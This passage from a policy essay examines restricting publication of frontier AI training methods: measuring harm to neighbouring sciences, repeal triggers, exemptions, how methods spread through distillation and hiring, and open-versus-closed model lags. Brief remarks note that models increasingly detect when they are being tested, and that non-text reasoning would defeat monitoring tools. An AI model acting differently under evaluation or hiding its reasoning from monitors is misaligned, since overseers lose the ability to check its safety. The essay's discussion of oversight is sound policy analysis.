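Comparing the two subjects gives the right estimate only if they would have grown at the same rate without the rule. Analysts should choose the comparison subjects in advance and publish that choice with evidence that both groups had been growing at similar rates before the rule. Papers from countries without the rule can serve as a second comparison, but an imperfect one, because scientists there would also lose access to withheld papers.

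A phased start would be better. If the rule will eventually cover four categories of methods, the government could add them six months apart in random order, and use the fields related to later categories as a comparison for those related to earlier ones. If decentralized training can't wait, the government could start with it and randomize the other three.

A lottery could also help measure how much an embargo harms other sciences, which nobody has done yet. When reviewers agree that a paper needs a delay but can't decide between three months and six, they could choose at random. Comparing how often other sciences later cite the two groups of papers would then show how much harm the extra three months had done.

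Small effects will be hard to detect. In the data of de Rassenfosse and colleagues, the standard deviation of citations was about 1.6 times the average. With that much variation, analysts would need roughly 3,000 papers in each of the four groups (exposed and comparison, before and after) to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent fall in citations, or about 300 per group for a 40 percent fall. The embargo lottery would need about 150 papers for each embargo length to detect a 40 percent difference, and collecting them could take years under a narrow rule.

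### When to narrow or repeal the rule

Because of this uncertainty, the law should require the government to narrow the rule whenever the best estimate of harm crosses a threshold, unless the government can show that something else was responsible. If the law waited for statistical proof, the rule could do serious damage to a small field for years before the evidence became conclusive.

With six measures, one may cross its threshold by chance, so a reasonable trigger would be two measures crossing their thresholds at once, or one doing so for two consecutive half-years. The office would then have 60 days to remove the category closest to the affected field or to exempt that field. Waiting times and submissions should count from the first year, since citations take too long to accumulate.

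The rule should be repealed if a neighboring field's submissions or citations fall by 30 percent relative to the comparison group, or if narrowing the rule hasn't brought the measures back within their limits after a year. A 30 percent loss would be close to the lower estimate of the loss for work around secret patents, so the neighboring field would be harmed almost as much as if the rule had targeted it.

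### Exemptions, rulings and expiry

Written exemptions would prevent some of this harm. They should depend on what a paper contains, not on its stated purpose. They could reasonably cover proofs without a large-scale implementation, applications of methods that are already public, and replications of published results. A convergence proof would then be exempt even if it mentioned language models. None of the exemptions should cover the few methods on the restricted list, such as decentralized training.

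An exemption needs to protect the journal and the employer as well as the author. Journals and employers have less reason to demand clearance for an exempt paper if they can't be punished for releasing it. The law should also forbid funding agencies from adding stricter conditions without publishing a reason, since such conditions are how the burden on pathogen research grew.

Authors who are still unsure could send a one-page description at the start of a project and ask for the two-week ruling suggested earlier. If they claim an exemption, the office should answer within three working days. A favorable ruling should bind the government, including prosecutors, for the whole project unless the method changes substantially. The office should publish its rulings without names or technical details, so that others can learn what is allowed.

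Finally, the whole restriction should expire automatically. The wartime patent system shows why. A recommendation from one of four agencies could get a secrecy order imposed, but all four had to agree to lift it, which could take two to six months. According to a 1945 letter that Gross quotes, the agencies' natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. Officials cleared the backlog only by making release the default. They gave the agencies 90 days to list the inventions that should stay secret and released the rest. By the end of 1945, fewer than 800 orders remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

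Annual renewal alone is not enough to keep restrictions short. The 1951 law limited each order to one year unless an agency renewed it, but the orders that de Rassenfosse and colleagues studied still lasted 4.1 years on average, and the longest lasted 23. A restriction on AI papers should therefore end after two years unless the legislature votes to renew it, with the independent report on the harm to other sciences published at least three months before the vote. If the report is late, the restriction should lapse, so that nobody can prolong it by failing to measure the harm.

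## Checking whether the restriction slows the spread of methods

Legislators who vote on renewing a restriction also need to know whether it has slowed the spread of methods. This is harder to measure than the harm to other sciences, because papers are only one of the ways methods spread. A rival can get a company's unpublished method by discovering it independently, hiring someone who knows it, breaking into the company's computers or studying its products.

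### Seven routes around a withheld paper

| Route | Options that slow it | Options that hardly affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | Recipe rules, review and embargoes, by removing clues | Tiered access, if the public tier reveals that a solution exists |
| Researchers changing employer | Tiered access, if few people know the method | Recipe rules, review and embargoes |
| Theft | Tiered access, if the top tier is small and secure | Recipe rules, review and embargoes |
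| Distillation (training on another model's outputs) | Tiered access, if the host limits bulk use of the model | Every rule about papers |
| Clues in released products | An embargo that covers products | Recipe rules, review and tiered access to papers |
| Publication in countries outside the rule | None | Every rule about papers |
| Research by AI systems | Monitoring of what AI systems do on large clusters | Every rule about papers |

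The table omits control of use because that restriction doesn't slow any of these routes. It instead keeps a method out of monitored training runs, however the developer obtained it.

A researcher who moves to a rival takes everything she remembers with her. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. She can't lawfully take files, but her old employer would struggle to prove that an idea in the rival's code came from her memory. Withholding papers may even make methods spread faster through hiring, since rivals will pay more for people who know things they can't read. Employers could afford to keep departing staff on paid leave until a six-month embargo on their work ends, but not a five-year one.

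Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-funded government. He adds that stolen secrets may already be behind the frontier, and that a government can guard the methods it steals, so they may spread no further. But hidden government projects may be the very groups the restriction was meant to keep from learning these methods.

Foreign publication weakens any national rule. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) surveyed ten open-weight model designs from January and February 2026. Their developers included companies in the United States, China and Canada, and Raschka later added two models from India. If only the United States restricted papers, American companies could still read Chinese work, while Chinese companies would lose access to American work. American officials might welcome that, but the methods in the Chinese papers would spread as before.

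AI systems that do research are the newest way for methods to spread, and could become the most important. Scher suggests that inspectors use classifiers to check the prompts and outputs of AI systems on monitored chips, or let those chips run only approved models. People would probably object less to close surveillance of AI systems than of scientists. However, running a model takes relatively few chips, and anyone with its files can copy it. These systems would also help everyone who has them rediscover restricted methods sooner, so a delay measured today probably overstates the delay the same rule could achieve in two years.

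### How long secret methods have stayed secret

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. The company said that it had used reinforcement learning and that o1 did better with more training and more time per problem. It didn't publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after the o1 preview. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it released the parameters of DeepSeek-R1 with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The paper also described two approaches that hadn't worked, which is information companies rarely share. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, described a broadly similar method the same week.

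So OpenAI's secret lasted about four months after the product appeared, and at least two groups seem to have been close behind. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it had a product, so DeepSeek's true lag was longer than that. The announcement also gave competitors two valuable clues, that reinforcement learning worked and that longer thinking was worth the extra computation. An embargo on only the paper would have left both clues public.

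A method can stay secret longer when no product uses it and few people are looking for it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, devised a system equivalent to RSA. The next year his colleague Malcolm Williamson worked out the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. Academics took about two years to rediscover the key exchange and between three and four to rediscover Cocks's system. GCHQ kept both methods secret until 1997, but for the last twenty years the secrecy mostly hid who had been first.

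Frontier AI today looks much more like the o1 case, with many well-funded groups working on the same problems and watching one another's products.

### Copying a model without its method

Distillation passes on a model's behavior. A developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't learn which optimizer or architecture produced the stronger model, but it may not need that information to reproduce the behavior.

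In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development and said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they found, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

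China rejected the accusations the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that American developers also use. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said she hadn't read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (*Global Times*, 2026).

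Both sides claim more than they can show. The agencies list models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but the dates still don't fit. The list also omits OpenAI's reasoning model o1, so it is poor evidence that DeepSeek copied R1's reasoning from OpenAI.

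Moonshot said in its defense that K3 improved mainly because of the company's own inventions, including a new optimizer and a form of attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another, that needs less computation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘宗明, 2026) adds that the next version, K3.1 Pro, improved again after Anthropic had strengthened its defenses against distillation. But *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further post-training. Another model's answers are most useful at that stage, and Moonshot could have collected them before the defenses improved.

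Distillation is widespread, and a rule about papers wouldn't affect it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. Distillation probably explains part of China's quick catch-up, but nobody has shown how much.

### What the published lags measure

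Several groups track how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar comparisons, including Barry's October 2026 cybersecurity estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute gives its own cybersecurity figures in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

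| Source | Skills | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 3 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Planning furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 |

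The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even unintentionally, so the longer figure may be more accurate. Estimates for a single model can also vary with the test. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the best closed models when it came out in July 2024. On SemiAnalysis' composite of older tests, that release had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had launched in March 2023.

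All of these figures compare models, while a restriction on publication is supposed to delay the spread of methods. The lag in models can be longer or shorter than the lag in methods. A company that knows every method but has too few chips will still have a worse model. A company with few customers will too, if closed developers pull ahead by training on feedback from their users, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests they could. On the other hand, a company that distills can have nearly as good a model without knowing the method. Leading companies may also have reached the same scores months earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka points out.

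Measuring a method lag requires the history of a particular method. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, described the optimizer Muon in a blog post in December 2024. Moonshot published a version for larger models in February 2025 and released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a further variant, in July. Although nobody withheld anything, the published idea took seven months to appear in a very large model. Part of any lag is the time it takes to test a method at scale, and that part shouldn't be attributed to a restriction.

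### Signs that the restriction is failing

One warning sign is a model much more capable than its declared computation would suggest. Inspectors would estimate how capable a model trained with known methods and that much computation should be, then test the actual model. Scher thinks a surprising result could justify an investigation but not prove a violation. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from what went into it, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Inspectors also can't test models they don't know about.

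GLM-5.3, released by Z.ai in August 2026, shows how easily this test could mislead. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai wrote that "Scaling post-training is all we did" and that the model had the same base model as its predecessor. An office that counted only pretraining would have seen a large gain with no extra pretraining computation and might have suspected a leak. Efficiency also varies widely in the ordinary course of development. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread among the models of a single company. Efficiency ten times higher than expected shows that something changed, but the cause could be better data, distillation, hidden computation or a withheld method, and only the training code and records could settle which.

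An outside paper that matches a withheld one is much stronger evidence, because it proves that the method is no longer secret, though not whether the method leaked or was found independently. If the new paper has different notation, different settings and its own record of failed experiments, its authors probably found the method themselves. To make leaks traceable, the office could give each institution in the top tier a copy that differs in harmless details, such as the fifth digit of a learning rate. An outside paper that repeated one of these details would point to the copy it came from. If no matching papers appear, that is only weak evidence that the method hasn't spread.

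A shrinking lag between models is the weakest sign that methods are spreading. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grew because Moonshot hadn't released a newer model, not because of any change in the spread of methods. If closed developers held every new model back for an extra month of safety tests, the measured lag would fall by a month. Between 2025 and 2026, the lag AISI measured in cybersecurity shrank while the general lag Epoch AI measured grew slightly, without any compulsory restriction on papers. A change of a month or two after a rule takes effect therefore can't show whether the rule works.

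A better check would use embargoes that have just ended. The office would ask other developers, in confidence, whether they had already found the method, and ask for dated code or experiment logs as proof. Suppose it does this for 20 methods after six-month embargoes, and others had found eight of them. The share still undiscovered is 0.6. With the constant chance of rediscovery assumed earlier, e^(−6/m) = 0.6, so the average time to rediscovery is

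m = 6 / ln(1/0.6) ≈ 12 months.

With only 20 methods, the 95 percent interval for m runs from about 6 to 28 months. This is wide, but would still be far better than the guesses that anyone setting an embargo must use now. The estimate would probably be too high, because hidden projects and many foreign companies wouldn't answer. If it were still below three months for some category of methods, the office should stop embargoing that category, since the embargo would mostly be delaying people who obey the law.

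### Slower spread and slower progress

Even if these checks show that a restriction works, and that rivals now get important methods a year later than they used to, a supporter of a full halt can still object that the leading companies keep using the methods they withhold. If the main danger is the first superintelligent system, it will probably come from one of those companies, so putting the runner-up fifteen months behind instead of three does little to reduce the danger.

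Comparing the restriction with a ban on research strengthens this objection. Scher guesses, very speculatively, that criminalizing frontier research would reduce total effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. If the rate of discovery is proportional to effort, a method that the field would have found in a year would then take 10 to 100 years. A restriction on publication leaves almost all frontier researchers at work and only stops them from telling one another what they find.

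The restriction does slow the leading companies somewhat, because they can no longer read one another's papers. If five companies each find ten different useful methods a year and all publish them, each ends the year with 50. If they all withhold them, but each learns half of the others' methods by other routes, each ends with 30. But the largest companies already withhold most of their best work, so a new law would have little further effect. It would slow them more if it also covered universities and small laboratories, but that would bring back the harm to other sciences.

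A lead can also be useful in itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived with strong abilities of the same kind and weak safeguards. This is Anthropic's account of its own decision and of a competitor's model, but the defenders clearly gained something from a few months' head start. As with embargoes, though, a rule about papers can't make a company use its lead for safety.

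So the objection succeeds against any restriction on publication used on its own. It is much weaker if governments also cap training runs and control which methods developers use in them. The leading developers then can't freely use the methods they withhold, and slowing the spread of methods directly slows the main remaining danger, a hidden project that relies on other people's results.

### Secrecy and power

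The opposite complaint is that restrictions on publication would work too well. If only a few companies and the governments that oversee them know how to build the strongest models, they could gain great economic and military power over everyone else. Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether the companies' systems are safe. Suppose a company finds a cheaper way to train models that reason in internal numbers instead of readable text. Safety researchers elsewhere would want to know immediately, because many of their tools for monitoring models rely on reading that text. Under a broad rule, they might learn about it only after the company had put such a model into use.

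Scher warns that officials could misuse the tools for verifying research restrictions. They could use them to repress political opponents, suppress legitimate science or spy on people. A lead of a few months may matter more as AI improves faster. Since January 2026, the average four-month gap has equaled 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which Epoch AI says is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress doubled in speed, the same four months would equal 16 points.

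One reply is that publication spreads power less than people hope. Performance at the frontier depends mostly on computation, as Mertens and colleagues found, so a university that reads a full frontier recipe still can't afford to follow it. The short lags suggest that nobody has a lasting monopoly on methods yet. This reply works best for a rule that covers only recipes, and badly for methods that run on cheap hardware, which spread power most widely and which governments would find hardest to control.

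Leading companies already keep methods secret for commercial reasons and don't have to tell anyone. A more practical answer to the worry about hidden dangers is a law requiring them to register with an independent office each method they withhold, and to publish any finding about its dangers even while the method stays secret. The company in the example would have to announce that its new models no longer reason in readable text, without explaining how it trained them. Outside scientists would then know more than they do now. If the law only restricted publication, these scientists would know less, and the companies could present their commercial secrecy as a public service.
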